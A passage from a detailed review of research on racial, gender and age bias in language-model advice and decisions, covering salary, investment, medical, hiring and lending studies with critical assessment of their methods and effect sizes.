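| Stated identity | 99% | 65% | 99% |
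| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Name | 5% to 11% | 0% | 9% to 36% |
| Past conversation | 0.1% to 2% | 0% | 0.2% |

*Share of prompts with a Black cue in which the model classified the user as Black. Ranges cover the different lists of names and collections of conversations.*

Even GPT-5.2 classified most users with distinctively Black names as White or unknown. It did best with the list that contains names such as Jadarius and Tyquan. Another list includes Jackson and Dominic, which many readers would not associate with any race. If an audit based on names finds no racial bias, the model may not have connected those names with race.

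Models' advice tended to differ more between users they classified as Black and White than between users whose cues were meant to signal those races. GPT-5.2, for instance, recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it classified the user as Black instead of White, but only $238 higher when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The larger estimate is uncertain because a robustness check in the paper's appendix does not mark it as significant. The classifications also came from a separate question that pressed the model to guess, so they do not show that it used race when it gave the advice.

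### What else a cue brings with it

The second explanation is that cues change other things about a prompt besides the apparent group. Tonneau and colleagues measured each prompt's reading level, the number of years of American schooling needed to understand it. Past conversations raised the level by about five years, names and stated identities raised it by one or two, and dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a year.

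Reading level was significantly related to the advice in all nine combinations of model and subject. For GPT-5.2, each extra year of reading level was associated with a salary recommendation $254 lower. By that estimate, a past conversation would lower the recommendation by over $1,000, whatever the user's race. For the other two models, recommended salaries rose with reading level. Race and reading level together explained only a small part of the variation in advice, so other features of the cues must matter too.

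A cue can produce a gap between groups even if the model never identifies the group. OLMo 2 did not classify any user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for users who wrote in African American English than for those who wrote in standard English, the largest salary gap by race in the study. It may have been responding to informal or unfamiliar wording rather than to race, though the effect on someone who writes this way would be the same. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not test a dialect associated with White speakers.

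### Topics in past conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed more than 34,000 real past conversations before questions from Kearney's study and gave them to three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The largest significant gap in recommended salary between any two demographic groups was $571, but recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

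The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the advice. Models recommended higher salaries to users who had talked about luxury travel and lower ones to users who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search. Some effects have no obvious explanation. For instance, models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor after a conversation about pets.

Conversation topics can create gaps between groups because different groups tend to discuss different things. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic features typically fell by only about 14%. Topic therefore doesn't explain most of the small differences between groups, although finer topic categories might explain more.

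Topic also makes only a modest difference in dollars. The salaries Gemma 3 recommended to two users from the same group differed by an average of $1,494 if they had discussed the same topic and $1,678 if they had not. For two users from different groups, the averages were almost the same as these, at $1,508 and $1,681.

The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to guess users' characteristics from their conversations. For five of seven characteristics, including age, ethnicity and religion, it did no better than always guessing the most common group. The exceptions were gender and English proficiency. This agrees with the finding that the other models very rarely classified users as Black based on their conversations. A single conversation seems to reveal little about race, but months of conversations stored in a chatbot's memory might reveal much more.

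### The 2024 dialect study

Dialect became a major subject of research on model bias with *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race. For each tweet, they measured how likely a model was to continue a phrase such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" with "intelligent", "lazy" and other adjectives. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, so that only the dialect differed.

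An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the results for each model. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The five adjectives it associated most strongly with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933.

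Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

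These decisions are artificial, since no court would convict someone over an unrelated tweet. The averages also come mostly from old models. Of the 72 combinations of model, texts and prompt behind the death-penalty figures, only 12 use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the rest use GPT-2, RoBERTa or T5. The evidence that the dialect itself matters is stronger, because neither a general bias against dialects, which the researchers tested with Appalachian English and others, nor a bias against misspelt text could fully explain the results.

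They also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback about its answers. The stereotypes the model gave when asked directly became more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those triggered by dialect hardly changed, moving from −1.15 to −1.03. They conclude that this training hides prejudice without removing it. The data fit that conclusion but come from only one pair of models.

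A small later test suggests that some of these associations persist. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini on 15 matched pairs of sentences. The models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred little formal education and a working-class background from African American English. But all three mostly answered "unlikely" for both dialects when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble.

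Tonneau and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects, perhaps because advising a writer is a different task from judging the writer's character. For example, a negative stereotype does not necessarily lead to worse medical advice, and could even make a model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

### Associations that direct questions miss

Names and group labels can also trigger stereotypes that a model rejects when asked about them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

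The preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), sets out a less direct test. It is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. A model receives a list of words and must write one of two names or labels after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office". The score is

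bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means that every pairing contradicts it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives a score of 1. The preprint reports bias across eight models for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

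The model cannot decline to answer in this test, and when it has to divide words between two labels it may use any association it has. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race, and writers have long used darkness for bad things and light for good ones. A second test avoids some of these problems by having the model make a decision. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then chose which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It was more likely to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate. This test still forces a comparison, and a model that assessed each candidate separately might show no gap.

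Reasoning before answering can reduce implicit bias in some newer models, but it does not do so reliably. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Letting Claude Opus 4.1 reason first reduced its average bias score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.41, though the two models may differ in other ways. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) or Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times).

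### Choosing between two names

The experiments on advice included the name as background information. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) instead had models choose the name. They gave five small open models sentences with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two first names fitted best. They collected 300,000 responses.

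The order of the names had the largest effect. Other things being equal, the odds of choosing the first name over the second were between 2.5 and 22 to 1, depending on the model. The models also tended to prefer female names, names popular in the 1980s over those popular in the 2010s, and common names over rarer ones.

Race had the weakest effect. The paper says all five models favoured stereotypically White names, but its estimates are slightly negative for two of them. For the other three, a White-sounding name raised the odds by about 12% to 21%. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested, so its exact figures should be read with some caution.

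The preference for older names is not clearly a bias. Someone who has just turned 45 is more likely to have a name from the 1980s than one from the 2010s, and several other sentences also described adults, such as people at a 20-year school reunion. A model that uses a name to guess an age is often right. The preference for female names is harder to justify, because the researchers wrote the sentences to be neutral about gender.

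## Advice that changes with who is asking or being recommended

If a user says that her brother loves fishing, a chatbot should take that into account when it suggests a gift. But the user's race should have no bearing on the starting salary it recommends. Many requests fall between these two, and it can be hard to tell useful tailoring from bias.

### When tailoring is legitimate

Tailoring is easiest to defend when it follows a preference the user has stated. But *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that Llama and Gemma models recommended university programmes that matched men's stated interests better than women's. Even when the prompt described a strong engineering background, the models made many suggestions in social policy to women and transgender users.

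Users may not notice when a model has tailored its advice to their identity. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users revealed their race deliberately or by accident, and that the chatbots obscured the influence of race when users asked about it. The researchers argue that chatbots should disclose this influence, which seems right because users can't correct an assumption they don't know about.

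Some people mention their identity because they want it to affect the answer. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of advice for autistic users, argues that a model should give somewhat different advice to someone who discloses autism. But the same answer can seem biased to one user and personalized to another, and the study's participants wanted to control how a model used their identity.

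The right behaviour is less clear when the user states no preference but groups differ on average. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that recommends safer investments to racial minorities. Some would call this justified because race correlates with wealth and cautious investments may suit people with less money. Salinas and colleagues respond that such a policy should at least be a deliberate choice by someone who has weighed its drawbacks. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) goes further and calls it discrimination to apply even an accurate group average to a person who has revealed nothing about their own preferences. This argument is especially strong for a chatbot because it can ask users what they prefer.

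### Factual questions after a past conversation

For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) wrote questions about health, salaries, law, government benefits and politically charged facts. They designed the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking. Tonneau and colleagues later reused the health, salary and legal questions.

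Each question followed a real conversation from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. PRISM records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered every question after every conversation.

On some subjects, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5% of questions. The table shows the direction of the average differences.

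| Subject | Compared with White users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | Lower for other groups | Higher for women (Llama 3) and non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Seeking medical help | Advised more often for most groups, less often for users of mixed ethnicity | Advised less often for non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Legal rights | More favourable answers for Black users, less favourable for users of mixed ethnicity (Qwen3) | More favourable answers for women and non-binary users (Llama 3) |
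| Government benefits | Less consistent than for gender | Women and non-binary users less often told they qualify |
| Politically charged facts | More liberal answers for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users | More liberal answers for women and non-binary users |

*Where the table names no model, the pattern held for both.*

The models gave older users lower salary recommendations and more conservative answers, and were less likely to tell them to see a doctor. The last difference is worrying because many symptoms are more dangerous in older people.

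The average gaps were small, however. The largest salary gap was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the paper plots the differences by race and gender on a log-odds scale that extends to roughly 0.1, enough to raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5%. For the health and legal questions, the researchers chose the versions where each model's answer was least certain, so answers to ordinary questions would probably change less.

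Some of the smallest gaps may be due to chance. All the answers that follow one conversation share whatever was unusual about it, and Kearney and colleagues did not allow for this when they estimated average bias. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that individual conversations can have large effects, so the intervals Kearney and colleagues published are probably too narrow. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not apply well to Black Americans.

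PRISM asked some participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so the political results may instead come from models agreeing with opinions that users had already expressed. That would still be a fault in an answer to a factual question, but it would not be a response to the user's identity.

A stated identity can have a much larger effect than one signalled by past conversations. On the salary questions, Weeber and colleagues found a gap of $7,849 between users who said they were 18 to 34 and users who said they were 55 or over. When real past conversations signalled these ages instead, the gap was $177 and not significant.

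### What to ask for in a salary negotiation

Born and colleagues found much larger gender gaps in advice on negotiating a job offer. They sent 80,000 prompts to four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini) and changed only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

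The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate, such as flexible hours or a severance package. Although the prompts included nothing about children or family, the odds that a model would give remote work or parental leave a higher priority were more than twice as high for women as for men. For stock options, the odds were about 40% lower for women. The researchers had 500 American adults rate how well each term fitted the role of caregiver or breadwinner, and the models' gender differences followed these ratings closely (a rank correlation of −0.71).

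These results are hard to reconcile with those from Kearney's salary questions. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women there, and Weeber and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women with any cue. The studies used different models and different prompts. Born and colleagues asked for a negotiating target and a range instead of a single starting salary. Giving both kinds of prompt to the same models could show which difference matters.

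### How much to invest in shares

Groups can also receive different advice because they ask different questions. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately from the model's reaction to a stated gender. They had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, selected the requests that did not reveal the writer's gender, and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random.

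GPT-5.2 recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less into diversified share funds for prompts written by women and labelled "woman" than for prompts written by men and labelled as male. The content of the prompts accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, and the label for the other 0.54. A counterfactual audit, which changes the label but not the content, would detect only the 0.54 points.

Stating a race made almost no difference. The estimated difference between "I am Black" and "I am White" was 0.03 points, and the standard error implies that any true difference is probably smaller than about a third of a point. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more strictly on race than on gender. They also warn that such training would target explicit statements of race like these, so names or dialect might still have an effect.

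The gender gap appears in more than one model. Foltyn and Olsson, in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, changed "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models from five companies and found that the models advised women to put 1.8 points less into share funds. The gap shrank when the prompt included more detail about the investor, but did not disappear. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-4o, which assumed that men had more money than otherwise identical women. Adding the person's district sharply reduced the gap.

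### Advice about another person

In an early audit of advice, Salinas and colleagues varied the name of someone the user was dealing with. They wrote 42 prompts about buying goods, hiring staff, elections, chess and sport, and inserted 40 names associated with Black or White men or women. They ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. In one group of prompts, the user wanted to buy a bicycle and asked what to offer first.

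| What the prompt said about the bicycle | Black man selling | White man selling | Black woman selling | White woman selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $86 | $226 | $61 | $81 |
| Make, model and year | $340 | $351 | $336 | $332 |
| The same, plus a value of $500 | $394 | $396 | $393 | $394 |

*GPT-4's average recommended first offer.*

Without any facts about the bicycle, GPT-4 seems to have estimated its value from the seller's name. A user has little reason to complain about a low opening offer, because the seller bears the cost.

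More detail in the prompt did not always reduce racial gaps. When the prompt did not describe the house, GPT-4 recommended similar offers to Black and White sellers. When it included the house's size and city, the offers to White sellers were about $27,000 higher, and some answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding an estimated price reduced the gap to less than $300. However, adding the amount of money a city council candidate had raised created a 7-point gap in the predicted chance of winning, in favour of White names.

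Racial gaps in the salary offers were small, and their direction varied. GPT-4 suggested $1,340 more for Black software developers when the prompt included nothing about their experience, and $2,110 less for Black lawyers when the prompt included how long they had worked.

### Which doctor to see

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) tested whether a doctor's name affects how often models recommend them. Each prompt described a patient and asked the model to choose one of five invented family doctors. The researchers randomly varied every doctor's rating, number of reviews, fee, experience and other details, and used names such as "Dr. Priya Sharma" to signal gender and ethnicity. They collected 40,068 usable responses from six small open models and GPT-4o-mini.

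Before analysing the data, the researchers decided to treat any effect smaller than 1.5 percentage points in either direction as not meaningful. If the choice were random, each doctor on the list would have a 20% chance of being chosen.

| Change in the doctor's details | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | +30.5 to +32.3 |
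| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 | −21.0 to −19.1 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | +7.6 to +9.3 |
| Last on the list instead of first | −6.2 | −7.3 to −5.0 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | +1.7 to +4.0 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | +1.7 to +3.9 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | +1.8 to +3.2 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | +0.3 to +2.4 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 | −0.8 to +1.3 |

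The models favoured women and most minority groups. For Black names, this is the reverse of the racial gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. The intervals for female, Hispanic and South Asian names lie entirely above the margin of 1.5 points. The interval for Black names includes 1.5, so that effect may or may not be large enough to matter. The interval for East Asian names lies within the margin, which is good evidence that these names made no meaningful difference on average.

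The evidence about ethnicity is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, and a planned check found that models favoured some names over others within the same combination. A few favoured names could therefore have produced part of a group's advantage. Gillani and Baig suggest that training against prejudice may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

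The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. They mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons.

The researchers also ran a small pilot with four newer Claude models, which chose East Asian doctors 31% to 36% of the time and White doctors 12% to 19%. The gap could come from the lists of doctors, because all four models saw the same 50. If the East Asian doctors on those lists happened to have better ratings or lower fees, every model would show the same pattern.

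### Products for a named group

Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for ten products for each of 15 groups, such as Asian women or White men. They collected 15 responses per group, or 225 in total, and looked for words that were typical of each group's list. Their main method compares how often a word appears for a group and for a reference group (White people or men):

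z = (log odds of the word for the group − log odds for the reference group) / standard error

The researchers counted a word as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96. The distinctive words included "hair", "oil" and "beard" for Black people, "rice", "tea" and "facial" for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for White people. No word was distinctive for Latino people. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and several words only just passed the threshold, so some may have passed by chance.

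They also trained a classifier to identify the group from the text after removing explicit references to race and gender. It distinguished the lists for other racial groups from those for White people with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy for gender was only 70% and varied widely. A third method, which measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ, again linked rice and green tea with Asian people. The results for gender are unclear because the paper's table lists "shaver" and "smartwatch" as distinctive words for men and none for women, while its text says that men had none.

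These differences are hard to interpret because GPT-4o had to imagine recommending products for the named group and explain why its members "would need or benefit from" each one. A model that gave everyone the same list would have followed this instruction poorly. Some differences are useful, since hair products that suit one hair type may not suit another. Others, such as rice for Asian people, look more like stereotypes, but the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from stereotyping and how much from following the prompt. A better test would be to request products for someone with a stated hobby and budget, and signal the group only through a name.

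### Which gaps are large enough to matter?

The gaps in negotiation advice could matter to a single user. A woman who asks for $15,915 less than a man with the same qualifications may well be paid less, and later percentage raises would widen the gap in dollars. Even Llama's gap of $1,594 would matter if it recurred every year. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice or whether employers agree to the higher figure, so the effect on pay is unknown. Advice that steers an aspiring engineer towards social work could reduce that person's pay even more.

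The average salary gaps after past conversations are too small for most users to notice, since $400 is half a percent of an $80,000 salary. The investment gaps are also small for someone with $100,000 in savings. A difference of 1.8 points moves $1,800 out of shares, which costs about $72 a year if shares earn four percentage points more per year than the alternative. On the same assumption, the 0.54 points due to GPT-5.2's reaction to the label would cost about $22 a year.

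Eloundou and colleagues note that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so gaps too small for any single user to detect might still reinforce stereotypes overall. In health advice, a small average gap can also hide a serious error for a few people. If a cue makes a model one percentage point less likely to recommend seeing a doctor, 10,000 more people in every million go without that advice, and some of them may be seriously ill.

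The tilt towards women in doctor recommendations hardly affects patients, who are sent to a doctor with much the same rating and fee either way, but it matters more to the doctors. With equal numbers of men and women on the lists, a gap of 2.5 percentage points means that a woman is recommended about 213 times for every 1,000 times she is listed, which is 13% more than the figure of about 188 for a man.

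## Judgements about job applicants, borrowers and patients

Chatbot users can ignore advice they distrust, but job applicants, borrowers and patients have less control when a model judges them for someone else. They may never see the prompt or even know that a model read their file. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

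### Hiring studies that disagree

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions and added a name that signalled race and sex. Compared with White men with similar records, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Averaging by race alone would hide most of these differences, since Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants.

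These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a slight preference can push some applicants over a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar White men, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower.

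In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write over two million emails telling job applicants the outcome of their application. The prompt did not give the outcome, so the model had to choose it. Across seven kinds of job prompt, Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models, and the gap between the most and least favoured groups was between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

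The gaps depended heavily on the prompt. When it described applicants as "somewhat qualified", a Mistral model accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women. When it called them "highly qualified", the model accepted 98.5% of both. The prompts contained no résumé, so in unclear cases the model had little information besides the name.

Gaebler and colleagues, by contrast, gave models whole applications from real teachers, including transcripts of video interviews, and found that women and most minority applicants did better. To test whether the models were matching minority teachers to the racially diverse Texas district where they had applied, the researchers replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups.

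Smaller studies add to the disagreement. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models gave higher average scores to Japanese résumés with female names, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, while Llama 3.3 70B gave them its largest penalty. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies, and some models rewarded named applicants of every race while others penalised them. A model that rewards or penalises names equally for all groups has no gap between groups, but it would be unfair to applicants if only some résumés contained names.

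### Are newer models different?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of bias depends on when a model came out. They tested 14 models by adapting the method of the 2004 résumé experiment and a larger, later study. For about 6,000 real job advertisements, they created 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name sounded Black or White. They then asked each model to answer yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview.

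GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

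Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but a single old model is thin evidence for a difference between generations, particularly because other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5:

| Study | GPT-3.5's task | By sex | By race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Favoured Black women, penalised Black men |
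| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a full application from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Write an email with the outcome | Favoured women | Hispanic women did best, Hispanic men worst |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer "yes" or "no" to an interview | Favoured men | Favoured White applicants |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so the four teams may have tested different ones. But the tasks also differed greatly, and a model's age alone cannot explain why the same family of models favoured women in three studies and men in the fourth. Gaebler and colleagues also tested other models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that models already generally favoured women and minorities.

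The release date does not predict the size of the gap either. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out four months apart, yet the first favoured Black names by 3.0 points and the second by a negligible 0.2. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.7 points. None of these studies compared the same model before and after the training that supposedly caused the change.

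### Same work history, different salary

The most detailed recent hiring study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found that men fared better than women. The researchers took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations or languages, and a few descriptive words.

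Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and two small models from the Llama and Mistral families) assessed every version in two roles, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. Each time, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715 (0.98% to 2.82%).

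The male and female versions also differed in their descriptive words, so this gap is not purely a response to the applicant's sex. In one example, the female version is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the male version is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". An employer could reasonably expect to pay a technical lead more. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they combined the male name, title and pronouns with the female descriptive words, and the reverse. They used only the Black and White versions of 300 of the résumés, and tested four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then.

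| Model | Recruiter: male name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: male-coded words | Senior expert: male name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: male-coded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (n.s.) | +1.0% | −0.2% (n.s.) | +1.5% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +0.5% (n.s.) | +1.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.0% | +1.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +0.5% (n.s.) | +2.9% |

*Effect on the estimated salary. "n.s." marks effects that were not significant after a multiplicity correction.*

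The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for 32% to 59% of the total gap. These four results are the study's best evidence that the models valued identical men and women differently. For GPT-4o-mini, the wording could explain the whole gap.

Across 15 comparisons of salary estimates, the senior role narrowed the gap between men and women in seven and widened it in two, so it did not reliably make the models fairer. It had a larger effect on the average estimate, which it changed by 3.6% to 9.4% in four of the five models.

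The job lists showed less sign of bias. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men, which may be because the male versions of the résumés contained leadership phrases. The small overlap in titles between men's and women's lists is weak evidence of bias, because two lists from an identical prompt overlapped no more in a small check with GPT-4o-mini. The written recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés.

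Differences by race varied between models. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The cues used to signal race may be part of the problem. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but recognised the White ones only 8% of the time.

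The male advantage in salaries and the female advantage that Gao and colleagues found in interview decisions could both be real, though they seem to conflict. A model asked for a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and its training text describes a world in which men are often paid more. Interview decisions are more obviously a question of fairness, so developers may have worked harder on them. This explanation would also fit Born and colleagues' finding that models recommend higher negotiating targets for men. Nobody seems to have tested it by asking the same models for both a salary and an interview decision on the same résumés.

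### When the model takes the decision

A model working as an agent makes decisions as part of a longer process, and small biases could build up over the steps. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for this effect with 48 invented files describing 24 job applicants, 12 borrowers and 12 emergency patients. Each file appeared under names that signalled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model had to decide whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the case, and give a score.

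The simplest prompt told the model to decide directly. Others told it to reason step by step, to simulate a debate between two reviewers, or to state whether it needed more information before deciding. The test covered three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, though two of the Claude models did only the hiring task. Despite the benchmark's name, each decision took a single call to the model, and the model never received any information it requested. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to instructions that resemble an agent's work, but provides little evidence about agents that use tools over many steps.

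These instructions did not consistently increase the differences between groups. The researchers tested 34 combinations of model, field and prompt by shuffling the name labels within each file thousands of times and checking whether the real group averages differed more than the shuffled ones. Four combinations still showed significant differences after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, two with the direct prompt and two with the simulated debate.

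In all four, White men had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. The clearest case was Claude Sonnet, which advanced 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women with the direct prompt. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign. When Claude Haiku reasoned step by step, however, it gave Black men the lowest scores. The spread was larger, at 4.5 points, but narrowly missed statistical significance.

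The researchers checked that their software could find bias by testing it on a simulated model that took 25 points off every applicant with a Black woman's name. The software detected the disparity, so a fault in the code is unlikely to have caused the null results. But the penalty was at least nine times as large as any of the four surviving gaps, and simulations are a better guide to what the test could miss. In hiring, the test would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's run-to-run noise 98% of the time, but one of 0.5 standard deviations only 66% of the time.

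An early draft of the paper had reported a large disparity that turned out to be a statistical mistake. The researchers had subtracted the lowest of the six groups' scores from the highest and compared the result with the difference between two identical runs. Six random scores spread more widely than two, so the first figure is larger even if names have no effect. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ,

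expected spread of six scores / expected difference between two = 2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

The draft's ratio was about 2.4, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from this mismatch. The researchers then used two or three repeated runs of each input to estimate how far six scores would spread through noise alone. The median ratio was 0.88 when measured against that spread. The same error can occur in any audit that compares more than two groups but measures its noise floor from pairs of runs.

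No combination in lending showed a significant difference after correction, with either Claude Haiku or Llama. For loans, this test compared only the interest-rate tiers that the models assigned, and the researchers reported approvals separately. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them, yet replacing a White man's name with one from another group changed at most 8% of its loan decisions, so its result is better evidence against a large bias. But the test used only twelve invented loans, which cannot settle the question, and Bowen and colleagues found racial disparities in their study of mortgage decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran, who also tested hiring, lending and triage, found no significant difference after correction.

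### Pain ratings and opioids

Doctors in the United States give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. Young and Matthews tested models for this bias in two studies. In the first, they asked four open models to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller in six cases, such as a broken thigh bone or a kidney stone.

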